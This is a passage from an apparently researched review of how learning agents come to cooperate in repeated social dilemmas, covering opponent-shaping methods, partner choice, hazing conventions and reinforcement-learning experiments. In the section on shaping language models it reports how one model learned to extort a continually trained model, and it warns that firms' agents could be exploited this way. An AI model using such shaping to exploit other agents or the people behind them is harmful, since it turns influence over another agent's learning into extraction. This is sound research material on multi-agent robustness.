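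DUOS agents cooperated with copies of themselves in 93% of rounds over a lifetime, and in almost every round by the end. However, an agent playing a copy of itself received the average of the two agents' payoffs, so a learning rule gained nothing by making one copy exploit the other. This favours cooperation between copies, which makes the result weaker evidence that selfish agents with unrelated learning rules would cooperate. Agents whose rules came from separate training runs also learned to cooperate with each other.

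In a tournament with the payoffs used here, each pair of methods played lifetimes of 50 matches. The table shows points per round for four of the nine entrants. SHAPER, a simplified successor to M-FOS, uses a recurrent network's memory to track its opponent's learning. Lee and colleagues found that it performed slightly worse than its published results when they checked it.

| Method | Average over all opponents | Earned against an independent learner | Independent learner earned |
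|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 2.18 | 3.96 | 0.90 |
| LOLA with a fitted opponent model | 1.96 | 2.90 | 2.60 |
| SHAPER | 1.94 | 3.53 | 1.57 |
| M-FOS | 1.91 | 3.88 | 1.08 |

DUOS had the highest average even though it outscored only two of its eight opponents head to head, much as Tit for Tat won Axelrod's tournaments without winning matches. Its lead doesn't depend entirely on exploiting the independent learner, since without those games DUOS would still average 1.93 and LOLA 1.83. Across five different games, DUOS ranked first of the four methods that played them all. It did less well in some, coming third of five in the Coin Game, where its rule was almost identical to ordinary reinforcement learning.

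When DUOS was paired with an independent learner, both agents cooperated about half the time at the start of a lifetime. By the end, the independent learner cooperated in 93% of rounds and DUOS in 16%. To test whether DUOS's final strategy alone caused this, Lee and colleagues replayed the lifetimes with DUOS using that strategy throughout. The independent learner then cooperated in only 14% of rounds in the last match, and DUOS averaged 1.42 points over the lifetime instead of 3.96. The changes in DUOS's behaviour had therefore led the independent learner to cooperate.

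The independent learner averaged 0.90 points, less than the 1 point it could have secured by always defecting. A fixed χ = 3 extortioner can't push an opponent below 1 point in a long game. DUOS could because its strategy kept changing, so the independent learner was always adjusting to behaviour that DUOS was about to drop.

Lee and colleagues also tested DUOS against newly trained exploiters, which could see its current strategy before choosing their own. In the prisoner's dilemma, an exploiter earned only about 0.08 points a round more against DUOS than Tit for Tat did. That advantage was 0.11 before DUOS had trained against exploiters, but the drop is too small to distinguish from chance. The training helped more clearly in matching pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The exploiters' advantage in that game fell from 0.38 to 0.14.

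The tournament also shows that extortioners don't always end up cooperating. M-FOS and SHAPER averaged only 1.42 and 1.35 points when they played each other, not far above mutual defection. Both had trained only against independent learners. When M-FOS instead trained with a curriculum that gradually replaced independent learners with another M-FOS agent, the two agents cooperated almost completely. Mutual extortion seems to lead to cooperation only if the extortioners train enough with each other.

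### Shaping language models

Unlike these small networks, language models have already been exposed to human norms in training, which usually inclines them to cooperate. Piche and colleagues tested whether this protects them from the usual result of independent learning. They used standard reinforcement learning to train several open models in three social dilemmas, including an iterated prisoner's dilemma that they disguised by calling the moves A and B. The models became greedy in all three games. Some of the trained agents could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that cooperated too readily when set to low reasoning effort.

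Advantage Alignment gave better results. Piche and colleagues used it to train language models against current and earlier versions of themselves, which helped keep them robust to a range of opponents. The models learned to cooperate and to punish greedy players. A new agent trained against one of these models, whose weights were held fixed, became more cooperative and did not learn to exploit the model. One of the games required players to exchange messages in ordinary language, so the method isn't limited to choosing between two moves.

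Garcia Segura and colleagues showed that a language model can also learn to exploit another model's learning. They used two copies of Gemma 2, a small model of about 2 billion parameters. One copy, an independent learner, updated its weights after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, updated only after five games, so that its reward reflected the effect of its play on the first copy's learning. The shaper's prompt contained the result of the last round and a running count of earlier outcomes.

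Two independent learners ended in mutual defection and earned 1 point a round each. When an independent learner played a shaper, it earned 0.10 points a round and the shaper earned 3.96, close to the maximum. The shaper cooperated often at first, then cut back sharply. It held steady at a level that kept its opponent cooperating, before cutting back further. An independent learner given a summary of the current game's earlier rounds didn't get the same result, so the extra information alone doesn't explain the shaper's success.

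Garcia Segura and colleagues used the same method to produce cooperation by changing the shaper's reward. When they made mutual cooperation the shaper's most valuable outcome, every run ended with both models cooperating, and the independent learner averaged 2.86 points. They also considered rewarding the shaper for the sum of both players' points, but this leads to an equilibrium in which the shaper cooperates and the other player defects. With the haulage payoffs, for example, an accurate report from one agent raises the firms' total from 5 to 6 if the other agent is accurate, and from 2 to 5 if it is vague. An agent rewarded for the total should therefore report accurately whatever the other does, which lets the other exploit it.

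### Does shaping mainly help exploiters?

All of these methods reward an agent for influencing what another agent learns, and it can use that influence to exploit the other agent as well as to cooperate with it. LOLA exploits the least. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, the independent learner earned far more against LOLA than against M-FOS or DUOS. One likely reason is that LOLA looks only one learning step ahead. The other two learn from payoffs over many matches, so they can give up some payoff early to make an opponent cooperative and then take advantage of it.

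A defender of opponent shaping could reply that exploitation gives others a reason to adopt shaping too, after which they would cooperate. Foerster and colleagues' results support this for LOLA, since each agent did better by switching to LOLA whatever the other used. But they tested only a narrow range of ways to exploit LOLA, and wrote that it should be exploitable in some way unless it is itself an equilibrium. The poor results when M-FOS played SHAPER also show that agents can all use shaping and still fail to cooperate.

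The reply also depends on exploited agents being replaced or improved. But a firm that retrains its agent every night on the day's dealings might not notice that a competitor is influencing those dealings. Garcia Segura and colleagues warn that opponents could exploit language models in this way if the models keep learning from their interactions, even without access to the models' weights. If the firm stops retraining, an agent that adapts during a conversation may still be open to extortion, as the frozen agents in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* were. A competitor would need many practice games to find the right strategy, and these are easier to run if both firms use the same public model.

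The most promising protection in these studies is training against a wide range of opponents, including ones that try to exploit the agent. Piche and colleagues' fixed models withstood an agent that was learning to play against them. Exploiters gained little against DUOS in the prisoner's dilemma, but this was true even before it had trained against any. Neither result covers attackers that use messages to deceive or that have far more computing power than the defender.

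### How far the small experiments extend

Most of this evidence comes from two-player, two-move games with clear payoffs, played by very small networks. The network that learned from varied opponents had 128 units in its recurrent layer, and DUOS's update rule had fewer than 15,000 parameters. The in-context study suggests, without testing it, that large language models could learn to cooperate in the same way, because they already adapt in context and train on varied data. But training on varied text differs from playing thousands of games against random strategies. The text also includes many descriptions of the prisoner's dilemma, which may let a model recognise the game without inferring anything about its opponent.

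Piche and colleagues come closest to a realistic setting. Their finished model needs only its own observations, but their method uses both agents' advantages during training, so training requires access to both agents' rewards. Two competing haulage firms would therefore have to share their reward data, or each train its agent against simulated competitors. With simulated competitors, cooperation would depend on how closely they resembled the real agents.

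## When does the freedom to leave a partner sustain cooperation?

The agents in the earlier sections had to keep playing whoever they were paired with. But a haulage firm whose competitor sends vague reports can stop exchanging reports with it and find another partner. Researchers use "partner choice" for any rule that lets agents choose or leave their partners.

The freedom to leave a partner covers three different powers. An agent may be able to leave a partnership after seeing how the other agent behaved in it, to refuse a partner or stay out of the game before the first round, or to select partners by reputation, based on how they treated others. Most of the theory starts with leaving because it requires only the agent's own experience.

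The freedom to leave has two opposite effects on cooperation. It lets a cooperator get away from a defector without retaliating, so no cycle of retaliation starts. But it also lets a defector get away before its partner can retaliate, and the threat of retaliation sustains cooperation in the ordinary repeated game. Which effect is larger depends mostly on what kind of partner an agent can expect to meet next.

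### When a fresh partner is always available

The worst case for cooperation is an endless supply of new partners who know nothing about an agent's past. If they all cooperate from the first round, an agent that defects against each partner and then leaves earns 5 points every round. At δ = 0.9 that comes to 50 points, compared with 30 for an agent that cooperates and stays. Tit for Tat and Grim Trigger don't help, because the defector leaves before they can retaliate.

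A population can protect itself from serial defectors by starting every partnership with a hazing period, a few rounds in which both partners defect. An agent that follows this convention cooperates from then on. A serial defector goes through the same opening rounds, defects in the first round in which its partner cooperates, and leaves, so it must go through the hazing period again with its next partner.

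| Opening rounds of defection | Total for an agent that stays | Total for a serial defector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 50 |
| 1 | 28 | 28.95 |
| 2 | 26.2 | 21.96 |
| 3 | 24.58 | 18.48 |

One round of hazing is almost enough, and two are plenty. The serial defector gains T − R once, but then has to go through another hazing period, earning P instead of R for n rounds. Cooperation therefore holds if

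(R − P)(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ) ≥ T − R.

With the payoffs used here, R − P and T − R are both 2, so the sum in brackets must be at least 1. One round of hazing contributes only δ, which is always below 1, so it is never enough. Two rounds are enough if δ is at least 0.62. Longer hazing lowers the threshold towards 0.5, which is also the threshold for Grim Trigger because endless hazing is the same as permanent mutual defection.

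Takako Fujiwara-Greve and Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara analysed this kind of game in 2009. *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) explains that the game has no equilibrium in which everyone cooperates from the first round of every new partnership. There are equilibria in which partners defect at first and cooperate later, provided the opening defections last long enough. Economists often call these rounds of mutual defection a "trust-building phase". The idea is that agents build trust by staying when they could have left.

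Hazing lowers payoffs considerably because agents must repeat it whenever a partnership ends, whatever the reason. Suppose δ = 0.9 means that chance separates one pair in ten after each round. With two rounds of hazing, 19% of pairs are in their hazing period at any time, so at most 81% of moves are cooperative. Mistakes add to these losses. If an accurate report arrives garbled and the receiving firm leaves, both firms must start again with someone new, and each loses 3.8 points compared with carrying on.

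Berker and Conitzer (2024), in *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts*, looked for the hazing period that sacrifices the least payoff but still deters defection. They had AI agents partly in mind, since a trading bot may be able to conceal its identity more easily than a person can. Their agents follow an agreed sequence of moves and restart it with a new partner if the current one deviates. No harsher punishment is possible in this setting, because a partner facing one would leave.

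They proved that the best sequence always consists of a hazing period followed by the sequence's highest payoff, repeated forever. Players can lose fewer points to hazing if the game has a move between cooperation and defection. In their example, each player earns 4 points from mutual defection, 5 from half-hearted cooperation and 8 from full cooperation, and a player who defects on a full cooperator earns 14. Compared with full cooperation, each player gives up 4 points in a round of mutual defection and 3 in a round of half-hearted cooperation. The total of 7 is more than the 6 points a player gains by defecting later. The mutual defection must come first. If partnerships opened with half-hearted cooperation, a serial defector could earn 11 points every round by defecting on a new partner each time.

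In the haulage example, two firms might share nothing at first, then road closures, and only later loading slots. Finding the best such schedule is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case, although Berker and Conitzer's algorithms were quick in their tests. Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker (2025), in *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts*, extended the analysis to games in which the two players have different payoffs, as a large firm and a small one might.

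Hazing also has a weakness that these calculations leave out. Any two new partners would both earn more if they agreed to skip it. But a serial defector would agree to skip it too, so the convention protects a population only if agents keep to it even when both partners would earn more by skipping it. A designer doesn't necessarily have to impose the convention, since the reinforcement learners in *Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) arrived at a hazing period through training.

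### Who is left without a partner

So far we have assumed that an agent that leaves always finds a partner as good as the last one. This is often unrealistic, because cooperators that find each other stay together and stop looking. The agents still looking are then disproportionately defectors, so a defector that leaves a cooperator will probably do worse with its next partner.

The simplest models of the freedom to leave use a rule called Out-for-Tat, under which an agent leaves a partner who has just defected and stays with one who has cooperated. *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2016) models a population in which every agent uses Out-for-Tat and either always cooperates or always defects. Two cooperators stay together until chance separates them. Every other pair breaks up after one round, and all unattached agents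 pair up again at random.

Suppose the payoffs are those used here and chance separates one pair of cooperators in ten after each round. Let q be the share of cooperators among the unattached agents. A defector gets a new partner every round and averages 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q, points a round. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability q, and they stay together for ten rounds on average, each earning 3 points a round. Otherwise it meets a defector, earns nothing and leaves after one round. A cooperator therefore averages 30q/(1 + 9q) points a round.

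| Cooperators in the population | Cooperators among unattached agents | Cooperators earn per round | Defectors earn per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 0.85 | 1.15 |
| 50% | 24% | 2.28 | 1.96 |
| 76% | 40% | 2.61 | 2.61 |
| 90% | 59% | 2.80 | 3.35 |

Cooperators and defectors earn the same when cooperators make up 76% of the population. If the cooperators' share rises above this, defectors find enough cooperators to exploit and do better, and if it falls a little below, cooperators do better. The two types therefore coexist indefinitely. If the share falls below about 11%, however, cooperators meet each other too rarely and die out.

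At 76%, a defector earns about half the 5 points a round it could get from an endless supply of cooperators. It does badly because most cooperators already have partners, not because other agents retaliate or know its history.

This works only if partnerships last. At these payoffs, coexistence requires a δ of at least 0.83, at which two cooperators stay together for about six rounds on average. Tit for Tat makes cooperation the best reply at a δ of only 0.67, because a player using it can defect in return without having to look for a better partner.

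The mixed population earns 2.61 points a round, almost as much as the 2.62 earned by a population that hazes every new partner for two rounds. Agents in the mixed population lose points when they meet defectors, while agents in the hazing population lose them by deliberately defecting on newcomers. Berker and Conitzer suggest a similar trade-off, in which a population may lose fewer points by tolerating a few agents who exploit each new partner than by hazing everyone.

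Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo, in *Leave and let leave*, found the same kind of coexistence without requiring any agent to use Out-for-Tat. Here too, each agent either always cooperated or always defected, but it had its own rule for whether to leave after its partner cooperated and whether to leave after its partner defected, which gives eight possible strategies. In simulations with 400 agents and T lowered to 4, new agents copied strategies in proportion to the points those strategies earned, with occasional mutations.

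How much the agents cooperated depended largely on their lifespan. With an average lifespan of five rounds, cooperation almost disappeared. With 50, the population came to cooperate substantially whichever strategy it started with. With 20, it could end up with either little or substantial cooperation, and sometimes moved between the two.

One run with long lifespans started with cooperators that never left. Defectors quickly invaded and exploited them. As these cooperators died out, the defectors had fewer partners to exploit, and cooperators using Out-for-Tat took over much of the population. Defectors remained, mostly ones that stayed with any cooperator that didn't leave them.

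In a more complicated 2010 model by Izquierdo and colleagues, agents could also retaliate within a partnership. Cooperation in that model also depended on Out-for-Tat players coexisting with defectors, and Tit for Tat remained rare. In the simpler model, adding delays before agents found new partners didn't change the conclusions.

Cooperation fares better in Athena Aktipis's 2004 Walk Away model, where agents move around in space and leave partners who defect. *Principles of cooperation across systems* describes this rule as a general form of the one foraging animals use when they stay where conditions are good and otherwise move on. Cooperators using the rule can take over a population of defectors, partly because agents in space can't always find a new partner at once, so defectors spend more time alone.

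Cooperators who walk away also lose payoffs while they search for a new partner, and they lose more if partners are scarce. *The opportunity cost of walking away in the spatial iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2019) points out that the earlier work left open how well the strategy works when population density varies, players make mistakes, or offspring settle at different distances from their parents.

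### Does leaving raise cooperation in the long run?

These models allow only a few strategies, so they can't show whether cooperation would survive more inventive opponents. Graser and colleagues removed this restriction by representing each strategy as a machine with any number of internal states. In each state the agent cooperated or defected, or, in the half of the simulations that allowed it, left its partner. New partners knew nothing about each other, and some pairs also separated by chance. Each simulated population had 100 agents.

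Cooperation was at least as high with the option to leave as without it for every combination of δ and the benefit of cooperation that they tried. It was 42% higher on average across these combinations, but they warn against giving the exact figure much weight because it depends on the largest benefit they tried. Even under the best conditions, average cooperation stayed below 80% because populations kept returning to universal defection.

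The freedom to leave rules out every equilibrium in which agents cooperate from the start, so it is surprising that it helps cooperation at all. Graser and colleagues give two main reasons why it does. To explain the first, they compare two strategies that both defect once and then cooperate. If the partner defects later, one strategy defects until chance separates the pair, and the other leaves.

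A single defector does better against agents that leave than against agents that retaliate, because leaving frees it to exploit someone else. But when there are more defectors, they mostly meet each other among the unattached agents, while the cooperators stay in pairs. For an agent that has been cheated, leaving is worse than retaliating only if the next partner is very likely to be a defector. Graser and colleagues proved that in any mixture of these two strategies and Always Defect from which cooperation eventually prevails, the agents that leave outperform those that retaliate.

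The other reason is that populations escape universal defection more quickly. The way out described earlier, which starts with Suspicious Tit for Tat spreading by chance, requires a high enough δ. The option to leave adds another way out, which requires no minimum δ. Agents that defect and then leave score the same as other defectors, so they can spread by chance. Once they have spread, the population can be invaded by a strategy that defects once, stays, and cooperates from then on if its partner has also stayed. An agent using this strategy loses nothing against agents that leave, and it gains whenever it meets another agent with the same strategy.

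The same newcomer could upset the stable mixture of 76% cooperators and 24% defectors. Everyone in that mixture leaves after a defection, so the newcomer scores the same as a defector against them. When two newcomers meet, they defect once and then cooperate until chance separates them, averaging 2.8 points a round instead of 2.61. Staying after a mutual defection works like the handshakes that Harper and colleagues' strategies learned. Graser and colleagues proved that indirect invasions can upset any equilibrium with a finite number of strategies, as in the game without leaving.

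Their model leaves out mistakes, which would cause substantial losses in a population with an established hazing convention. It also assumes that unattached agents find new partners before the next round. The 42% is an average over very long runs in which cooperation repeatedly collapses and recovers, so it can't be used to predict what will happen if a particular group of cooperating agents gains the option to leave.

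### What refusing and reputation add

The power to refuse gives agents a minimum payoff. Suppose a haulage firm can earn 1.5 points a day by planning its own routes without exchanging reports. This is more than the 1 point from mutual defection, so a firm surrounded by defectors does best to stay out. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of research on such games, cooperators, defectors and agents that stay out can all persist if staying out yields more than mutual defection. The usual result, though, is an endless cycle in which defectors spread among cooperators, staying out becomes more attractive than playing, and cooperators return once few defectors are left.

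Agents with several partners at once can also change the network of ties between them. Francisco Santos, Jorge Pacheco and Tom Lenaerts modelled this in 2006. Each of their agents made the same move with all its neighbours, and an agent tied to a defector tried to replace that tie with one to a neighbour's neighbour. If agents changed their ties fast enough compared with how quickly they copied more successful neighbours, cooperators eliminated the defectors instead of coexisting with them.

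The result is stronger partly because an agent in a network can gain or lose partners. In the pair models, a defector always has a partner, even if it is another defector. In a network, a defector can end up with few ties, while a cooperator gains more ties and earns points from each.

Reputation makes hazing unnecessary, because a serial defector's record follows it to its next partner. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* simulated agents that could see a score of how others had behaved, a system known as image scoring. When the simulation assigned partners at random, agents could use the scores only to decide how to treat the partner they had, and they cooperated in 52% of their moves. When they could also use the scores to choose partners, cooperation rose to 96%.

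Knowing a bad partner's record therefore helped much more when agents could avoid that partner. This result depends on the scores being accurate. Agents that gain by being chosen also gain by inflating their scores (discussed in a later section).

### What people do when they can leave

Zhang and colleagues also tested their model on 264 students in Beijing. The students played a prisoner's dilemma for money with anonymous partners. In one group, each pair had a 1/6 chance of being separated after each round. In another, everyone got a new partner every round. In the other three groups, pairs had the same 1/6 chance of being separated, but either partner could also choose to leave. The table shows how often the students cooperated.

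| Condition | All 60 rounds | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 51–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners can't leave | 72% | 64% | 80% |
| Partners can leave | 56% | 56% | 58% |
| New partner every round | 32% | 39% | 28% |

The students who could leave cooperated much more than those who met a stranger every round, and their cooperation held steady. This fits the prediction that cooperators and defectors will coexist. But the students who could leave cooperated less than those who couldn't, the opposite of what happened in Graser and colleagues' simulations.

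The time scale may explain part of the difference. In the simulations, leaving helped populations escape universal defection, but the students were never in that state. They cooperated more often than not from the start, so the option to leave had less room to increase cooperation and could still help defectors avoid retaliation. Zhang and colleagues also ran only one group without the option to leave. Students in the same group influence each other's behaviour, so an unusually cooperative group could account for some of the difference.

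The students' decisions to stay or leave show both effects described at the start of this section. When both partners had cooperated, each chose to stay 94% of the time. When only one had cooperated, the cooperator left in 33% of cases and the defector in 35%. So defectors were about as likely to leave a partner who might retaliate as cooperators were to leave a partner who had just defected.

The model, in which everyone leaves a defector immediately, predicted that 82% of players in this experiment would cooperate. Many students instead stayed and either retaliated or kept cooperating, perhaps hoping that their partner would change. This kept more cooperators in partnerships with defectors and probably lowered the cooperation rate.

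In experiments where people had several partners at once, partner choice generally helped sustain cooperation. David Rand, Samuel Arbesman and Nicholas Christakis reported in 2011 that cooperation declined over time in fixed networks, in networks that the experimenters reshuffled at random, and in networks where participants could change their ties only occasionally. Cooperation persisted when participants could change their ties often.

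Jing Wang, Siddharth Suri and Duncan Watts found in 2012 that even fairly infrequent chances to change partners raised cooperation considerably, and that more frequent chances added progressively less. Their participants played in groups of 24 and could propose new ties as well as cut existing ones. The two studies' results differ on how often people need the chance to change partners, but participants in both had some information about how others had behaved. Zhang and colleagues' students had no such information when they met a new partner.

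In Wang, Suri and Watts's experiment, cooperators playing with ordinary prisoner's dilemma payoffs avoided defectors mostly by refusing to form ties with them, and seldom cut the ties they already had. When the researchers changed the payoffs so that cooperators did cut ties with defectors, cooperation was higher and lasted longer.

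## Do learning agents discover cooperative partner choice?

The models in the last section either gave agents rules for leaving a partner or evolved good rules through selection over many generations. A reinforcement learner has to learn from its own score both how to treat a partner and which partners to keep. Each is hard to learn without the other, because cooperation brings no advantage until cooperators can find each other, and looking for cooperators achieves little while everyone defects.

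Researchers have tested whether populations of Q-learners can solve this problem. Their experiments differ most in what an agent knows about a new partner. If agents can see a new partner's last move, they can tell whether it just defected. If they can't, a defector starts afresh with each partner, and this is the case where theory predicts a hazing period.

### Choosing a partner by its last move

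In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) give their agents the most freedom. Every agent sees the last move of every other agent and picks one of them to play with. The chosen agent can't refuse, so an agent that many others pick plays many games in a round, while one that nobody picks plays only the game it starts. Each agent has two small neural networks, one for picking partners and one for choosing moves, and both learn only from the agent's own points. The payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0, so exploiting a cooperator earns 1 point more than cooperating with it, compared with 2 more in the haulage example.

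An agent choosing its move knows only its partner's last move, so it can follow just four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, copy that move or do the opposite. The paper calls copying Tit for Tat, although the partner may have made that move against a different agent.

The population went through four phases. For about the first 2,500 episodes, the agents picked partners badly, so a cooperator gained nothing from its good record, and almost all of them learned to defect. They then learned to pick partners who had just cooperated, in order to exploit them. Mutual defection fell steeply, although most agents were still defecting.

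This second phase helped cooperation because cooperators now played more games than anyone else, and those games became valuable as soon as some agents began to reciprocate cooperation. From about episode 5,000, agents also learned to defect against partners with a bad record, and exploitation declined. By episode 10,000 mutual cooperation was the most common outcome, and 90% of the chosen partners had cooperated in their previous game. The population had mostly settled after about 15,000 episodes, with Tit for Tat as the main strategy.

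The haulage payoffs show why defecting is then no longer worthwhile. Suppose everyone copies a partner's last move and picks only partners who have just cooperated. An agent plays two games a round on average, one it starts and one another agent starts, and earns 6 points. If it defects in both, it earns 10. In the next round nobody picks it, and the partner it picks defects in reply, so it earns nothing if it cooperates to get picked again. Defecting therefore gains it 4 points in the first round and loses it 6 in the next, which are worth 5.4 at δ = 0.9.

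The sum would be much the same if agents met at random and could still see each other's last moves. So once reciprocity is common, a visible record can deter defection without partner choice. But when Anastassacos and colleagues paired their agents at random, the agents quickly learned to defect and never learned a cooperative strategy. Partner choice seems to matter most at the start, when it brings extra games to the few agents that cooperate.

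When a copying agent retaliates against a defector, its own defection leads other agents to avoid it in the next round, even though it was enforcing cooperation. Agents that always cooperated escaped this penalty and earned the most in the third phase, while the copiers restrained the defectors.

The agents explored throughout, making 5% of their moves and 10% of their partner choices at random. With more exploration, the population passed through the phases faster but cooperated less in the end. With less exploration, it did not reach cooperation even when the researchers doubled the number of episodes.

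### When agents can only leave

*Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Leung and Turrini, 2024) studies agents that can leave a partner but cannot choose the next one. Twenty agents play in pairs for episodes of 20 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Before each round, either partner can leave, and the simulation then pairs all unattached agents at random. Each agent sees the last move of the partner it is about to play, even if that partner is new.

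These agents use very small tables instead of neural networks. An agent's partner has either cooperated or defected, and the agent is deciding either whether to stay or how to play, which makes four situations. With two choices in each, there are 16 possible strategies.

During the first 500 episodes, the agents learned to defect and switched partners most of the time. Over the next few thousand episodes, more of them learned to stay, either with any partner or only with partners who had cooperated (a rule called Out-for-Tat), but most still defected. Always Cooperate and Tit for Tat became common only after these two rules had become dominant. By episode 100,000, nearly 80% of the agents cooperated. In longer runs, cooperation levelled off at about 85% by episode 200,000.

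The agents probably learned Out-for-Tat first because it is the easier rule. Every type of agent benefits from staying with a cooperator and loses nothing by leaving a defector. Tit for Tat is beneficial only when there are enough cooperators to meet, and Out-for-Tat creates this condition by keeping cooperators together. In Anastassacos and colleagues' experiment, agents also became good at picking partners before they changed how they played.

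Agents that learned the rule also did nearly as well as agents that had it built in. When Leung and Turrini forced every agent to use Out-for-Tat, mutual defection fell sooner, but cooperation still ended only a little above 80%.

Some agents in these populations stayed with their partners even after a defection. Leung and Turrini studied loyalty in a second 2024 paper with Tom Lenaerts, "To Promote Full Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, Agents Need to Unlearn Loyalty". According to Russell and colleagues, that paper also assumes that agents know how a new partner has behaved.

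### Meeting strangers

In practice a firm may know nothing about a company it has never dealt with. Russell and colleagues kept the 20 agents, the payoffs and the 20-round episodes, but hid a new partner's record. To make up for this, they let an agent treat the first round with a partner, when it has no information, differently from later rounds, when it can respond to what the partner has just done.

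Within 100 episodes, the agents had learned to defect against strangers. This made leaving unattractive because the next partner would also defect, so many agents learned to stay after the first round whatever had happened. Others learned the reverse of Out-for-Tat and left a partner only if it had cooperated. This lets an agent exploit a naive newcomer and leave before the newcomer can retaliate.

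Behaviour in later rounds took much longer to change. At first, agents drifted towards defection in these rounds too. Between episodes 10,000 and 100,000, Out-for-Tat became the main rule for deciding whether to stay with a partner after the second and later rounds. Always Cooperate and Tit for Tat then displaced Always Defect over the next 900,000 episodes. Cooperation reached 75% at 5 million episodes and stayed near that level, while a control population with random matching soon learned to defect.

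So the agents discovered a hazing period of one round, although, as we calculated in the last section, one round isn't quite enough. The shortfall is only two points in a 20-round episode. An agent that defects once and then cooperates with the same partner earns 1 + 19 × 3 = 58 points, while a serial defector that exploits each partner in the second round and then leaves earns 1, 5, 1, 5 and so on, for a total of 60.

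But the serial defector needs every new partner to start cooperating in the second round, and many of the agents looking for a partner are defectors. If one new partner in ten keeps defecting, the serial defector's expected total falls to 56. An agent that leaves such partners and stays with cooperators still expects about 57.4. In one run that Russell and colleagues describe, the cooperators had all paired up with each other by episode 5 million, so the defectors could exploit only one another.

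Some agents also have to forgive the hazing. If two Tit for Tat players both defect in the first round, each copies the other in the second, and they keep defecting until one of them explores or leaves. If one player instead cooperates in every round after the first, it earns nothing in the second round, but the pair can cooperate from the third as long as neither leaves. Unconditional cooperators are easy to exploit in most of the models described so far, but here they help pairs start cooperating.

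### Why more flexible agents cooperated less

Russell and colleagues then let agents have separate policies for the first round, the second, and the third onwards. Agents could still have learned the earlier pattern by treating the second and third rounds alike, but they cooperated less, with mutual cooperation at about 60% after 10 million episodes. Most of them now defected in the second round as well as the first.

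Russell and colleagues think the extra freedom made learning harder. An agent with two policies has seven situations to learn about, which allows 128 strategies, while an agent with three policies has eleven, which allows 2,048. Agents also changed partners often, so they had difficulty telling which strategies led to lasting cooperation and which left them open to exploitation.

Longer hazing may be enough to explain the drop in cooperation from 75% to 60%. With two policies, about a quarter of the agents changed partners each round. If everyone defects in the first round of a partnership and cooperates afterwards, a quarter of all moves are defections, which leaves 75% cooperation. If hazing lasts two rounds instead, about 44% of pairs are in one of those rounds at any time, which leaves 56% cooperation. Both results are close to the observed figures, but the calculation assumes that both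 populations separate at the same rate and that nobody defects for any other reason.

On this reading, the more flexible agents may have found a safer convention that wastes more rounds, rather than simply failing to learn. As the last section showed, two rounds of hazing deter serial defectors much better than one. If so, a designer might get more cooperation by making partnerships last longer than by simplifying the agents.

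### Agents with other goals

In all of these experiments, each agent is rewarded only for its own points. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) mixed selfish agents with agents that had other rewards. They used a version of Anastassacos and colleagues' design, again with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Each population had 16 agents, eight of one type and one of each of eight other types, and trained for 30,000 episodes.

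Four of the types have rewards meant to encourage good behaviour. Utilitarian agents are rewarded for the total points of both players, and kind agents for every cooperative move. Equality agents receive a larger reward when the two players' points are closer. Norm-following agents lose 5 points whenever they defect against a partner who cooperated on the previous move, and otherwise receive nothing. Four other types have the opposite goals, and the ninth is selfish.

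Populations with a utilitarian or kind majority cooperated the most, in about 70% of moves. In most populations, the selfish agents learned to defect almost all the time, even though other agents could avoid them. This is very different from the earlier result, in which a population of only selfish agents learned to cooperate.

The difference probably comes from how other agents respond to a defector. In an all-selfish population, agents learn to avoid defectors and retaliate against them because both earn them more points. A kind agent is rewarded for cooperating with anyone, so it has no reason to do either. In the population with a selfish majority, many of the other agents chose selfish partners about as often as anyone else.

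The norm-following agents even preferred defectors. Their reward penalises them for defecting on a cooperator, but not for being exploited. Because 5% of their moves are random, they defect by accident in about 2.5% of games. These accidents lower their reward by an average of 0.125 points a game if their partners have just cooperated, but don't affect it if their partners have just defected, so they lose less reward by choosing defectors. In the population where they were the majority, these agents almost always cooperated, mostly chose aggressive or destructive partners, and were exploited by them. They earned fewer game points than any other type.

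A haulage firm could make the same mistake by penalising its agent for sending vague reports to honest competitors, because the agent could avoid the penalty by dealing only with dishonest ones.

Selfish agents cooperated most in the population with an equality-seeking majority, at close to 40%. The equality reward is 1 if both players make the same move and 0 if one exploits the other, so these agents do best by matching their partner's move. Matching works much like reciprocity and gives a selfish partner some reason to cooperate. But mutual defection earns the same equality reward as mutual cooperation, and the equality agents never learned to cooperate fully.

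### Longer records and punishment

If agents can see only one of a potential partner's moves, an agent could cooperate once to attract partners and then exploit them. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) instead gives each agent a public score that lasts its whole life, rising by 1 when it cooperates and falling by 1 when it defects. In some conditions, agents use these scores to pick a partner for the next ten rounds.

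In Dasgupta and Musolesi's study, agents can also punish each other. The punisher loses 10 points and the target loses 3. An agent that punishes a defector gets some of its points back, and its score rises by 2, while punishing a cooperator lowers its score by 3. The study compared punishment by the partner, punishment by outsiders and both together, each with and without partner choice, in populations of five agents.

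The results depended on the refund. When agents got back 12 points for punishing a defector, a net gain of 2, every population learned to cooperate, including those with random partners. When they got back only 7, a net loss of 3, the agents didn't learn to punish and no population settled on cooperation. The hope had been that agents would accept this loss because a better reputation would bring them better partners.

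Partner choice had only a modest effect when punishment was advantageous. Combined with punishment by partners, it raised cooperation somewhat and removed small cycles in which free-riding rose and fell. Combined with punishment by outsiders, it slightly slowed the rise of cooperation.

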